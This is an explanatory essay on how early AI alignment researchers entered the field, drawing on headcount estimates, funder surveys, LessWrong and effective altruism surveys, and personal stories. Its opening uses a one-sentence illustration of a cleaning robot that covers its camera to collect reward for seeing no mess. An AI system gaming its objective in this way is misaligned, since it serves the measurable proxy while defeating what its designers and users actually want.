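# How early AI alignment researchers say they entered the field

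## The question, the people and the possible routes

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a system to do well on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system can do well on the stand-in without doing what they want. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera detects no mess can earn the reward by covering the camera. Alignment researchers worry mostly about systems more capable than people, which could find much less obvious ways to serve the wrong goal and could then be hard to stop. AI safety is the wider field of preventing harm from AI, although many writers use the two terms as synonyms.

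In 2005 a handful of people worked on AI alignment. By 2019 there were between fifty and a few hundred, depending on the definition, and accounts differ on how they entered the field. In some, they came through LessWrong, a website about reasoning, and the small nonprofit whose co-founder wrote much of the site's early material. In others, they came through a research institute at Oxford and the book its director published in 2014, or through machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems that learn from data. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do whatever helps others most, overlaps with all of these routes.

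### The institutions

The oldest organisation in the field is the Singularity Institute, which the self-taught writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its researchers worked mainly on the mathematics of ideal reasoning and decision-making. Yudkowsky's essays became the founding material of the website LessWrong, which opened in 2009, and the readers, writers and local groups that formed around the site make up the rationalist community. A sister site for technical posts, the Alignment Forum, followed in 2018.

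The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects and the largest threats to them. The institute closed in 2024. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that a machine far more intelligent than people would be very hard to control, because almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to keep anyone from switching it off.

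The effective altruism movement got its name in 2011 and has its own local groups, funders and career advice. The advice comes mainly from 80,000 Hours, a charity founded the same year that has recommended AI safety work since the mid-2010s. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, made AI safety a focus area in 2016, according to the online *Timeline of AI safety*.

In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. At CHAI, doctoral students could work on alignment inside an ordinary computer science department.

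DeepMind started in London in 2010 and became part of Google in 2014. OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015. Both set out to build AI as general as human intelligence, and their safety teams began very small. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts DeepMind's technical safety group at three or four full-time researchers at the end of 2016, most of them recently arrived. The estimate for OpenAI and for Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, is 0.5 to 1.5. MIRI, with seven research fellows at the time, was still the largest group. Two years earlier, MIRI and FHI had done almost all the work in the field between them, on $1.75 million a year.

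### How many people there were

The fullest attempts at a headcount are two forum posts by Stephen McAleese. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) counted people whose work aims to reduce existential risk from advanced AI (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Combining part-timers into full-time equivalents, he estimated that there were about 300 technical researchers and 100 people in governance, policy and similar work. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) raised the figures to about 600 and 500.

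Those totals are for 2022 and 2025. For earlier years McAleese had no headcounts, so he took each organisation's founding year and current size and filled in the past with a rule. In 2022 he assumed that every group had grown in a straight line from zero. In 2025 he assumed that every group had been at its current size from the day it opened. Applying each rule to the list of technical organisations he published with it gives these figures:

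| Year | Organisations (2022 list) | Staff, straight-line growth | Organisations (2025 list) | Staff, constant size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 19 | 5 | 56 |
| 2015 | 3 | 22 | 5 | 56 |
| 2016 | 7 | 25 | 10 | 108 |
| 2017 | 7 | 39 | 11 | 110 |
| 2018 | 8 | 54 | 13 | 134 |
| 2019 | 8 | 80 | 13 | 134 |

The right-hand column is clearly too high for the early years. It gives DeepMind thirty safety researchers in 2010, the year the company started. When a reader who had been around in 2015 said he would have guessed at most 30 people for that year, McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high and attributed the error to the rule. Assuming straight-line growth works better but still gives DeepMind eight people in 2016, twice what AI Impacts found. Both lists also probably leave out small projects that started and ended before 2020, because they include only groups that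 McAleese could find years later, and only three of the seventy technical organisations in the 2025 list have a closing date.

Estimates from the time fall in the same range. McAleese's 2022 post collects estimates of about 30 technical researchers in 2017, about 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, found that 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018 and knew 37 of them to be full-time. He also cites a review of the 2019 literature that covered about 110 researchers. A reasonable estimate from these figures is 50 to 100 full-time technical researchers in 2019.

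The "few hundred" that people often quote includes a wider group of governance researchers, support staff, students and part-timers. The main record of that group is AI Watch, a website that Issa Rice began in October 2017 to track people and organisations in the field. It held 778 names when Leech looked, but many of them were inactive or worked on other global risks. Rice set no firm criteria for inclusion, and someone could qualify by writing a few original blog posts or running the office at a safety organisation. According to the site, it lacks many individual researchers, interns and former staff, as well as many start and end dates, so it is a poor basis for year-by-year figures. Hilton (2023) still used it in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for 80,000 Hours, and gave a range of 76 to 536 for technical staff in 2022.

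### Who counts as an alignment researcher

All of these counts start from organisations and forums whose stated focus is risks from advanced AI. Starting from published papers gives a very different group of people and a different answer about how they entered the field.

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm to sort 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints by topic. In the group they labelled alignment foundations, which deals with basic concepts, the most prolific authors were Stuart Armstrong of FHI, with 154 articles, and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, with 95 and 94. In the group on aligning systems that act in an environment, the top four were Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, all Berkeley professors. The theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and the applied work mostly as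 preprints. Someone listing early alignment researchers would therefore conclude that the field came out of MIRI and FHI if they used only the forum, or that it was a branch of academic robotics and machine learning if they used only the preprints.

The contrast grows with a broader definition of alignment researcher. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) uses a map of science that groups papers by their citations. Its clusters on robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are hostile or unfamiliar) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model) contain about 11,000 papers. A separate cluster on AI risk and the future of AI contains 1,268, and Toner and Acharya judged only about 41 percent of those relevant to safety. Most robustness researchers came to the subject because image classifiers made bizarre mistakes,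 which they could see without help from a website or a philosopher. If they all count as alignment researchers, machine learning is easily the most common route into the field.

Two other counts show how much the field's boundary can vary. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-data project at Georgetown University, includes algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning, and its report *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) excludes those subjects and covers only the three main machine learning conferences, which accepted 2,701 papers in 2019, nine of them about safety.

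Publication counts also miss some of the community's work. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched scholarly databases for work up to 2019 and found that interpretability accounted for most of the growth. They warned that a considerable amount of interesting research appeared only on blogs and in their comments, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work.

Leech thinks the narrow counts leave out too much. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI, and argued that the relevant part of their work might match the whole contribution of the dedicated groups, even if each unit of it were worth 80 percent less. One commenter replied that alignment probably needs people who are aiming at it, and that research done for other purposes rarely helps with the core problems. Whoever is right about the value of the work,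 the reply is more relevant to how people entered the field, because someone who studied adversarial examples for their own sake and never thought about advanced AI has no entry into alignment to describe.

That favours a definition by purpose. Riedel and Deibel's 2020 bibliography uses one, including research "motivated by, and substantively informing" the safety of transformative AI. Applied to people, the definition covers anyone who by about 2019 spent most of their working time on technical research that they saw as helping to keep advanced AI in line with human intentions, whoever paid them. But MIRI, FHI and effective altruists did much to spread the language of existential risk, so people who describe their work in that language are more likely than others to have met those groups. Before anyone answers a question, the definition therefore tilts the sample somewhat towards the community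 pathway, meaning entry through LessWrong, MIRI, effective altruism or their events and programmes.

### Four questions in one

The question "How did you enter the field?" has at least four answers. First exposure is where a person first met the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous, or the people who discussed it. The deciding influence is whatever the person says made them choose to work in the field. The training route is where they gained the skills and credentials the work requires. The fourth answer is their first job, which depends on who was hiring and who knew whom.

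Ana, an invented researcher, works on alignment full time in 2019. At sixteen she followed a link to an essay on LessWrong, found it odd and forgot about it. Five years later she read *Superintelligence* and decided the problem was serious and she might be able to help. She did a doctorate in machine learning under a supervisor with no interest in alignment. Her first job was on a company's safety team, and she applied because an adviser at 80,000 Hours told her about the opening.

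Ana first heard of AI risk on LessWrong, was decisively influenced by a book from FHI, trained in academia and got her job through effective altruism. In a survey of where people first heard of AI risk, she will correctly be counted under LessWrong. Going by her CV, she will just as correctly be placed on the academic pathway, which means entry through university research, a supervisor, a conference or a published paper or book. It is also unclear, perhaps even to Ana, whether the LessWrong essay made Bostrom's argument feel familiar when she came to it or whether she would have reacted the same way without it.

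### Where the routes join

The routes also share much of their history. Yudkowsky wrote many of his early essays for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that FHI sponsored. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited a volume on global catastrophic risks that included two chapters by Yudkowsky, and *Superintelligence* discusses Yudkowsky's proposals at length, including the idea that a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In early 2015 Tim Urban, who writes the popular blog *Wait But Why*, published a long two-part article on AI that drew heavily on Bostrom's book. A student who learned of the problem from Urban's article may never have heard of the Singularity Institute, though some of the article's ideas began there.

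Machine learning researchers had their own connections to this circle. In 2016 six researchers, three of them at Google Brain, wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Toner and Acharya describe it as an attempt to turn philosophical worries into technical problems that AI researchers could work on. On their citation map it is in the same cluster as *Superintelligence*, well away from the robustness papers. AI Impacts records several key researchers moving from MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI. Grants from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on large-scale risks, paid for much of the early technical work at universities. Leech guessed that perhaps a third of the work he classed as effective altruist safety research took place at universities. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* links five of the nine conference papers from 2019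 to a known safety organisation or funder.

Ideas also travelled the other way. In 2000, the year the Singularity Institute opened, Russell and Andrew Ng published an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their behaviour. The method later became central to CHAI's approach to alignment.

Tracing an idea back to its earliest source does not show how a person entered the field. Someone who read Bostrom and never visited LessWrong did not enter through LessWrong, even if Bostrom had read it. But the routes' shared history does undermine any tally that assigns each person one route and treats the routes as competing.

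### What people's own accounts can miss

Nearly all the evidence on how researchers entered the field is self-reported, usually years later, and people forget details and simplify their stories. A book or a striking essay is easier to name afterwards than two years of lunches with colleagues who took the problem seriously, so self-reports probably overstate the influence of texts and understate slow social influence. Reputation also affects what people report. A professor may prefer to cite a paper over a blog, and a member of the rationalist community may prefer to cite the blog. The results also depend on where the question is asked, since a survey posted on a forum reaches the people who read that forum.

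Survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from asking only those who entered the field and stayed, is harder to correct. In an invented example, 20,000 people read a book and 20 of them become alignment researchers, while 200 people attend a workshop and 10 of them do. Among working researchers, the book would look twice as important as the workshop, even though workshop attendees were fifty times as likely as readers to enter the field. A historian who wants to know where the field's members came from can use the first comparison. A funder deciding what to pay for needs the second, which interviews with working researchers cannot supply because they leave out the 19,980 readers who went on to do something else.

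People who entered the field and later left are also missing, and they may have come by different routes from those who stayed. If a route brought in many people for a year or two, but most then gave up or ran out of money, it would look minor in any later survey. Former staff and interns could show whether this happened, but they are among the entries missing from AI Watch, by its own account.

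## Two funder surveys of people in the field

Open Philanthropy funds AI safety research and the student groups, courses and conferences that bring people into it. To find out which of these worked, it ran two long surveys, in 2020 and 2023, asking people what had led them to their work. The answers are far more detailed than a CV or a headcount, but Open Philanthropy chose the respondents, mostly people with ties to effective altruism.

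The first survey ran from September to November 2020. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that its purpose was to learn how to support people doing longtermist work and increase their number. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important things anyone can do. In practice, this work mostly meant reducing risks from advanced AI, preventing catastrophic pandemics, or building effective altruism and the communities around it.

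### Who took the 2020 survey

The survey was open only to invited people. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in several fields, including technical AI safety, biosecurity and community-building, to recommend people who met four conditions. They had to be doing longtermist work or be interested in it. Open Philanthropy or its advisers had to expect their careers to do a great deal of good, and that expectation had to have risen substantially since mid-2017. Finally, they had to know effective altruism or related ideas well enough, or be close enough to someone in the community, that detailed questions about those ideas would not seem strange. A few invitees did not meet all four conditions.

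The rough test for the second condition was whether the adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their own second-favourite organisation to keep the person from losing all chance of working in the field.

Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take its survey and 217 replied, a response rate of over 89 percent. Each respondent could keep $200 or send it to a charity. Open Philanthropy estimated in the invitation that the survey would take two hours, but the survey team later guessed that three was more typical.

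Because of the condition about familiarity, the survey misses almost everyone who entered through machine learning. For example, a robotics researcher who began to worry about advanced AI because of failures in their own systems, and who worked on the problem at a university with no ties to effective altruism, would probably not have received an invitation. The survey can show how people familiar with effective altruism learned about it, but not what share of alignment researchers entered the field without it.

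The mid-2017 condition made the earliest researchers less likely to qualify. Someone the funder rated equally highly in 2014 and 2020 did not qualify, because its opinion of them had not risen. Rose thinks that most of the influences people described took effect between 2015 and 2018. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how people who worked at MIRI and FHI before 2015 got there.

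Many respondents were not alignment researchers. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) sorted them by the work they seemed likely to do in the next few years. The categories included technical AI work, AI policy, other policy, community-building and several kinds of research, as well as a large group whose plans were unclear, partly because respondents were fairly young. About 15 percent had clear interest or experience in two or more areas. Even if all 50 to 100 full-time technical researchers of 2019 had replied, they would have made up less than half the sample. The published scores for each influence combine all respondents.

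According to Rose, 39 percent of respondents held a doctorate or were working towards one, 68 percent had studied a science, engineering or mathematical subject, and 61 percent had at some stage attended one of fifteen top-ranked universities. People drawn in by the community could therefore also have a long academic education. The figures cover biologists as well as computer scientists, so they do not show how many respondents had trained in machine learning.

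### How respondents first met the ideas

Open Philanthropy asked each person for a one- or two-paragraph "origin story", and then asked how they had first learned about effective altruism or adjacent ideas. The adjacent ideas were most often rationality and Bostrom's work on existential risk, and occasionally the kind of futurism Ray Kurzweil popularised. This question is broader than asking where someone first heard that advanced AI could be dangerous. If a student heard a talk about global poverty in 2013 and first read about AI risk in 2016, the talk would count as the first exposure.

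A member of the survey team then read the answers and gave each person up to three tags, such as "80,000 Hours" or "personal contact". Most people got one tag, but about 15 percent got more, either because they had not made clear which source came first or because they had found several independently at around the same time.

The results can depend heavily on tagging, as the rule for personal contact shows. The team counted a friend only if they were central to the story. If a friend casually recommended *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry Potter, and the reader then spent months on LessWrong, the team credited the novel. They conceded that this distinction might be inconsistent.

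The team found that 79 of 217 first exposures, or 36 percent, involved a personal relationship in some way. Under the stricter rule the share was about ten percentage points lower, but personal contact was still the most common tag. Most introducers were ordinary friends, partners and relatives. No one appeared as the introducer more than twice, so a small set of recruiters does not account for these exposures.

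About 4 percent of respondents, or roughly nine people, first encountered these ideas in a school or university class, and about 2 percent through podcasts. All but one of the classes were in philosophy. The exception, a computer science class, is the only first exposure in the published results that clearly came from a technical course. Given who received invitations, this is weak evidence about machine learning researchers in general, but it suggests that even the technically trained people in this group seldom first encountered these ideas that way.

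Fewer people named Bostrom's work than named a class, so his writing can have been the first exposure for only a few percent of the sample. Some others encountered his arguments second-hand through Tim Urban's article on AI, whose readers were counted under the tag for *Wait But Why*. LessWrong and the Harry Potter novel introduced a somewhat larger share of people in this survey than in an open survey of effective altruists from the same year.

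Thirteen people described encountering two sets of ideas separately, usually effective altruism and either rationality or Bostrom's work. Some had found LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and only later discovered that the two were connected. The team had not asked about this and suspected the true number was much higher. Assigning any of these people to a single route would be arbitrary.

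The median age at first exposure was 20, and 27 percent were 18 or younger. The median year, which the team worked out from people's ages, was 2015. People usually have most of their research training ahead of them at 20, so this group probably tended to find the community before gaining technical expertise. A survey of established machine learning researchers who later turned to alignment would find the reverse.

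### Dividing the credit

Open Philanthropy asked respondents what had increased the good they could expect to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. It did not ask directly why they had entered the field. Respondents thought back to the age of 11, listed as many factors as they could, and chose the four most important. The question therefore does not separate the influence that decided someone's career from the training that made it possible or the job that followed.

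Universities probably received less credit because respondents were told to leave out advantages that most of their peers also had, such as going to university or doing well in school. Under this instruction, someone whose friends all went to good universities would leave out a computer science degree, even if it was essential to their alignment research. They would include a conversation with an effective altruist, because their friends had probably not had one.

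The answers produced 867 listings. Only 38 percent named a specific person or one of the organisations, works, groups and forums that the team was tracking. Rose reports that, within that 38 percent, organisations received roughly 40 percent of the credit, specific people 30 percent, written works 15 percent, and groups and discussion forums 10 percent.

As shares of everything people listed, those figures come to about 15 percent for organisations, 12 for specific people, 6 for written works and 4 for groups and forums. Another 11 percent were less specific influences that clearly came from the community, such as "conversations with EAs". Nearly all the rest, about half of all listings, had no clear connection to effective altruism or neighbouring communities. For example, people credited a supportive family or an open-minded temperament.

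The categories also overlap. 80,000 Hours counts as an organisation, but many people knew it as a website, and reading a careers guide online is much like reading a book. When someone listed its coaching, the team usually gave half the credit to the charity and half to the coach. MIRI ran some workshops and summer programmes with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, and each got half the credit for those. The large share for organisations therefore includes a good deal of reading and conversation, and it doesn't show that texts mattered little.

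The survey team also calculated three other scores. One was the proportion of people who mentioned an item anywhere in their answers about important factors. The other two used a list of 34 organisations, works and forums in and around effective altruism. Respondents rated how each had affected them, then picked the three that had helped most.

The ratings were converted into "impact points". An item earned 1 point if it had slightly helped someone, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, an answer each person could give only three times. Hindrance earned the same points with a minus sign. If someone ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped", the item earned the average of −1 and 3, which is 1. One person whom an organisation had helped a lot counted as much as ten whom it had slightly helped, so a different scale could have changed the order.

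The results changed considerably when respondents saw a list of possible influences. When they had to think of influences themselves, local and student effective altruism groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours. With the list, those groups fell to fourth or seventh, while Open Philanthropy rose from thirteenth or fifteenth to first or second. In 50 responses that the team examined closely, about a fifth of people named an organisation, work or forum among their top four factors but later ranked something else on the list higher. The team thought that people asked whether an organisation had helped them might sometimes answer whether they liked it instead. It recommended giving the four scores about equal weight and treating the results with some suspicion.

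Rose names seven influences that did well across many of the scores:

- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), mostly through its conferences
- local and university effective altruism groups
- FHI
- Bostrom's works
- Yudkowsky's works
- the works of Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about global poverty helped inspire effective altruism

OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong formed a second tier, with high positions on some scores and lower ones on others.

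LessWrong's place in the second tier understates its role in bringing people into the field, because respondents rated parts of that route separately. They rated the site before and after its 2017 change of management as two items, and Yudkowsky's writing, on which the site was built, as another. CFAR, which grew out of the same community, was also a separate item. The Oxford route was divided too, between FHI and Bostrom's works, but both reached the first tier. Since the same person could credit several of these items, the tiers don't show whether LessWrong or Oxford brought in more people.

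OpenAI did well for a different reason, which was how the survey weighted its respondents. The survey team and its advisers gave each person a weight based on their best guess of how much good that person's career would do, so someone with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with a weight of 50. OpenAI's employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact, so the company scored much better with the weights than without them. This is evidence about where people got jobs, and it does not show that OpenAI introduced anyone to the problem or persuaded them that it mattered.

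The weights may slightly offset the shortage of early researchers, because people with longer careers in the field tended to receive higher ones. They also build the funder's opinions into the results. The team stressed how uncertain its guesses were and reran the analysis without the roughly 30 percent of respondents who had the lowest weights, which hardly changed the main results. This reduces the concern about people the advisers knew too little about to judge, but it would not reveal a mistaken opinion about the people with the highest weights.

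CEA, CFAR and FHI came third, fourth and fifth by unweighted top-four listings, but each was listed by fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents, so a few different answers could have changed their order. The highest-scoring item on the list earned only about forty times as many impact points as the lowest, whereas the funder had thought before the survey that a few efforts might have had over a hundred times as much impact as others.

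University groups accounted for 65 to 75 percent of the impact credited to effective altruism groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone accounted for 40 to 55 percent. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, so those groups were partly a result of their existing interest, although organising them may well have deepened their commitment.

Rose notes that organisations and writings associated with rationalist ideas drew negative responses more often than others did, even when their net effect was strongly positive. Survivorship bias probably hides some of the negative effect, since few people whom an essay or workshop had put off the field entirely would have been invited to respond.

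### The funder's answers to its critics

Open Philanthropy was asking people which of its own grants had helped them, so the results may be biased. Respondents knew it could see who had written what, and some of them might want its money later. Several of the advisers who recommended people worked at organisations on the list. The survey team acknowledged both problems and told readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's own ranking, partly because respondents might have credited it for other groups it funded.

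The response rate is the team's strongest argument that its results are reliable. Only 25 people did not respond, too few to have changed the main results very much. If none of them had first met the ideas through a personal contact, the share of first exposures involving one would fall from 36 to 33 percent, and if all of them had, it would rise to 43 percent. The team did notice that people on the edges of its social network seemed somewhat less likely to reply. The response rate also doesn't establish whether the people the funder invited were representative of how alignment researchers in general entered the field.

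The team also pointed out that the open questions revealed no important influence missing from its list of 34. The closest was *Wait But Why*, which mattered to only a few people. This is less reassuring because the respondents came from the funder's network. Advisers who know the effective altruism community will tend to recommend people influenced by its familiar institutions, and those people will tend to name the same institutions.

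### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy later renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In March 2026 Asya Bergal, who works on its grants for bringing people into the field, published results from a second survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026). The 329 respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to. They included staff at AI companies, people at technical and policy organisations, and some promising newcomers. Respondents named the four influences most important to their careers, without a list to choose from. The table gives some of the most common answers and those most relevant to the routes in question.

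| Influence | Respondents (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Writing by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| LessWrong alone (included in Lightcone) | 12 | 4% |
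| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% |
| Writing by Scott Alexander, a blogger prominent among rationalists | 9 | 3% |

Respondents could list several of these influences, so adding the rows gives only a range for how many people named at least one. Between 4 and 6 percent named Bostrom's writing, FHI or both. Between 11 and 19 percent named at least one of Yudkowsky's writing, Lightcone and Alexander's writing. 80,000 Hours alone had more mentions than either set. A survey that offered only LessWrong, Oxford and machine learning as answers would therefore have missed some of the most common influences in this group.

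Bergal's table of influences includes no doctoral supervisor, university department or machine learning paper. Her examples of what respondents wrote include a partner and their own curiosity, but neither is in the table. The table may leave out influences unrelated to organised efforts to bring people into the field, so supervisors could be missing even if respondents named them.

Bergal acknowledges other weaknesses in the survey. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose work the survey was meant to evaluate. People found through a programme's own contacts are more likely than others to credit the programme. Respondents also knew who was asking, so they may have had the funder's grants in mind. Both effects would inflate one of the post's main findings, that 60 percent of respondents listed something her team was funding among their top four influences.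 Bergal says the team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data.

The dates are a bigger problem for the early history of the field. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when there were more student groups and training programmes than in 2012. FHI and Bostrom could therefore have been much more important ten years earlier, despite their low figures in the survey.

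### What individual stories add

Bergal could not publish the survey's free-text answers, so she asked several people for their stories. For most of them, the AI model Claude summarised how the person had come to the work, and the person's own lightly edited account of what mattered most followed. The difference between the summary and the account is especially clear for Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

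Someone handed Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then took a master's degree in machine learning and began a doctorate to prepare for AI safety work. In 2022 he started doing safety research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of the effective altruism movement. He paused his doctorate and in early 2023 joined MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. He developed a research plan there, found his first colleagues and started Apollo.

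When asked what had been most important, Hobbhahn named people he looked up to who were already thinking about AI safety when he was starting out and who nudged him towards it. He also credited the grants, which removed his worries about money and a stable career, then MATS, and then the people who encouraged him to found Apollo and the donors who paid for it. He did not mention the book. As with the invented Ana, his route depends on the question. His first exposure points to Bostrom and FHI, his degrees to the academic pathway, and his own list of influences to the community. Even the first step is hard to credit entirely to the book, since he got the book from another person.

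Neel Nanda, who later led research at Google DeepMind into how trained models work internally, read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14, which led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. He attended a rationality summer camp at 17 or 18 and then spent time with the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but he still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague". On a call, 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could try the work without being certain about it, and put him in touch with people doing it. After graduating in 2020, he did internships at FHI, DeepMind and CHAI. He says that over that year AI safety went from an abstract concern to a realistic job for him.

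Nanda first tried the work about six years after meeting the community. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, had a similar gap. He read the Harry Potter novel and LessWrong at school but did not expect human-level AI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020, while working on a physics doctorate. If asked in 2019, Kidd would have said that LessWrong had not brought him into alignment, but today he might reasonably say that it started him on the way.

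Others were worried about AI before they met anyone who shared their concern. Max Nadeau, who later made grants for technical safety research, decided at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well. He did not know anyone was working on the problem until he met the AI safety community at Harvard.

Bergal acknowledges that she picked these stories partly to illustrate her case that more people should work on bringing others into the field. She also chose people who had started safety work within about the previous five years, so none of them is a typical early researcher. Her most direct comment on the earlier period draws on her general experience as a grantmaker. She thinks that before 2023 many more of the people doing valuable AI safety work arrived through effective altruism, whereas newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly.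 She has worked at the funder only since 2021, so her comment is better evidence for the years just before 2023 than for the field's first decade.

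## Surveys of LessWrong readers, effective altruists and machine learning researchers

Open Philanthropy surveyed people it had selected. LessWrong readers and effective altruists have also run surveys open to anyone who saw the link, and AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed thousands of machine learning researchers. Hardly any of these respondents worked on alignment, but most alignment researchers came from these three groups. The answers show roughly how big each group was, what its members did, and how many of them knew or cared about risks from advanced AI.

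### LessWrong readers

Scott Alexander ran the first LessWrong survey in 2009, the year the site opened. His *Survey Results* covers 166 people with a median age of 25. On average they had been reading the site, or the blog *Overcoming Bias* before it, for just over a year. Turnout rose to 1,090 in 2011 and peaked at 3,083 in 2016. A forum post, *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott’s original survey*, reports about 300 responses for 2017. Later organisers got 61 replies in 2020 and 558 in 2023.

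These numbers depend a lot on where the organisers advertised. In 2016, they also sought out people who had left LessWrong for other sites. Many respondents were barely involved. In *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander could confirm that only 519 of the 1,090 had ever posted on the site. However, some people close to the community had not heard of the 2012 survey until he mentioned it. A reasonable guess is that LessWrong had a few thousand active readers at any one time, plus an unknown number of occasional ones.

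The occupations in that survey and in *2014 Survey Results* give an idea of who these readers were:

| | 2011 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,090 | 1,503 |
| Students | 470 (43%) | 553 (37%) |
| Computing other than AI | 366 (34%) | 583 (39%) |
| AI | 43 (4%) | 42 (3%) |
| Mathematics | 15 (1%) | 121 (8%) |
| Philosophy | 39 (4%) | 36 (2%) |
| Held a doctorate | 65 (6%) | 105 (7%) |

Only about 40 people in each survey did AI work of any kind. Some alignment researchers may have ticked mathematics or philosophy instead, but on the straight-line estimate, the whole field had only about 19 technical staff in 2014. If all of them had replied, they would have made up little more than 1 percent of that year's sample.

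The large number of students is more informative. Half of the 2011 respondents were between 21 and 30, and 38 percent had no degree yet. Most who later did alignment research would still have had to train for it elsewhere, usually at a university. Only one of the 1,090 respondents in 2011 had heard of LessWrong in a class, while 196 had come from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and 259 from other blogs. By 2014, a quarter of respondents had come from the novel.

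Most LessWrong readers who answered Alexander's surveys did not consider AI the greatest threat to humanity. In 2011, when he asked which catastrophe was most likely to wipe out most of humanity, 16.5 percent chose "unfriendly AI", the site's term for advanced AI with goals harmful to people, and 17.8 percent chose an engineered pandemic. In 2014, 16.2 percent chose AI. One reader reanalysed the 2011 data and found that people with stronger ties to the site, measured by time there, how much of Yudkowsky's writing they had read and other users' ratings of their posts, were more likely to choose AI. The essays may have persuaded them, or people who already found the idea plausible may have been the ones who stayed.

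More readers sympathized with the work than feared AI above all else. In 2014 readers rated MIRI's mission 3.9 out of 5 on average and its effectiveness 3.2. The 1,011 who answered a question about donations to MIRI and CFAR had given an average of $512, though at least three-quarters had given nothing. Those figures imply a total of about $517,000, which is a lot even allowing for CFAR's share and for exaggeration, since MIRI and FHI together were spending $1.75 million a year at the time. Before 2015, then, the site's readers gave the field money as well as recruits, and someone who entered through a job at MIRI may have owed the job partly to LessWrong donors without being a reader.

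### Effective altruists

The surveys of effective altruists include a more direct question about routes, but it covers how people found the movement, not how they came to AI risk. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues asked 813 self-described effective altruists where they had first heard of the movement. The most common answer was LessWrong, named by 255 people (31 percent), followed by friends (15 percent) and Giving What We Can (10 percent), whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. Only 5 percent named 80,000 Hours.

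A later comparison between survey years gives LessWrong's share for 2014 as 39.1 percent, based on the same 255 people. The earlier figure is their share of all 813 respondents, while the 39.1 percent can be reproduced by excluding the 68 who skipped the question and the 92 who answered "other".

Either figure may be too high, because the organisers posted the survey on LessWrong but could not get it onto the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. They also sent it to mailing lists for MIRI and for people who had attended CFAR's workshops. At least 288 of the 813 respondents arrived through the LessWrong link. Hurford and colleagues acknowledged the problem at length, but they also had an independent check from 80,000 Hours' survey of its own members, in which LessWrong ranked second, behind CEA, among the places where members had learned of the movement. It seems safe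 to say that LessWrong was one of the movement's main sources of members in those years, though the precise number is uncertain.

When asked which causes they supported, with no limit on the number, 332 of the 813 included risks from AI. Seventy-seven had given money to MIRI, compared with 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. Support for work on existential risk was fairly similar whatever link people had followed to the survey, at 46 percent among those who came from LessWrong, 40 percent among those from the movement's Facebook group and 34 percent among the organisers' personal contacts.

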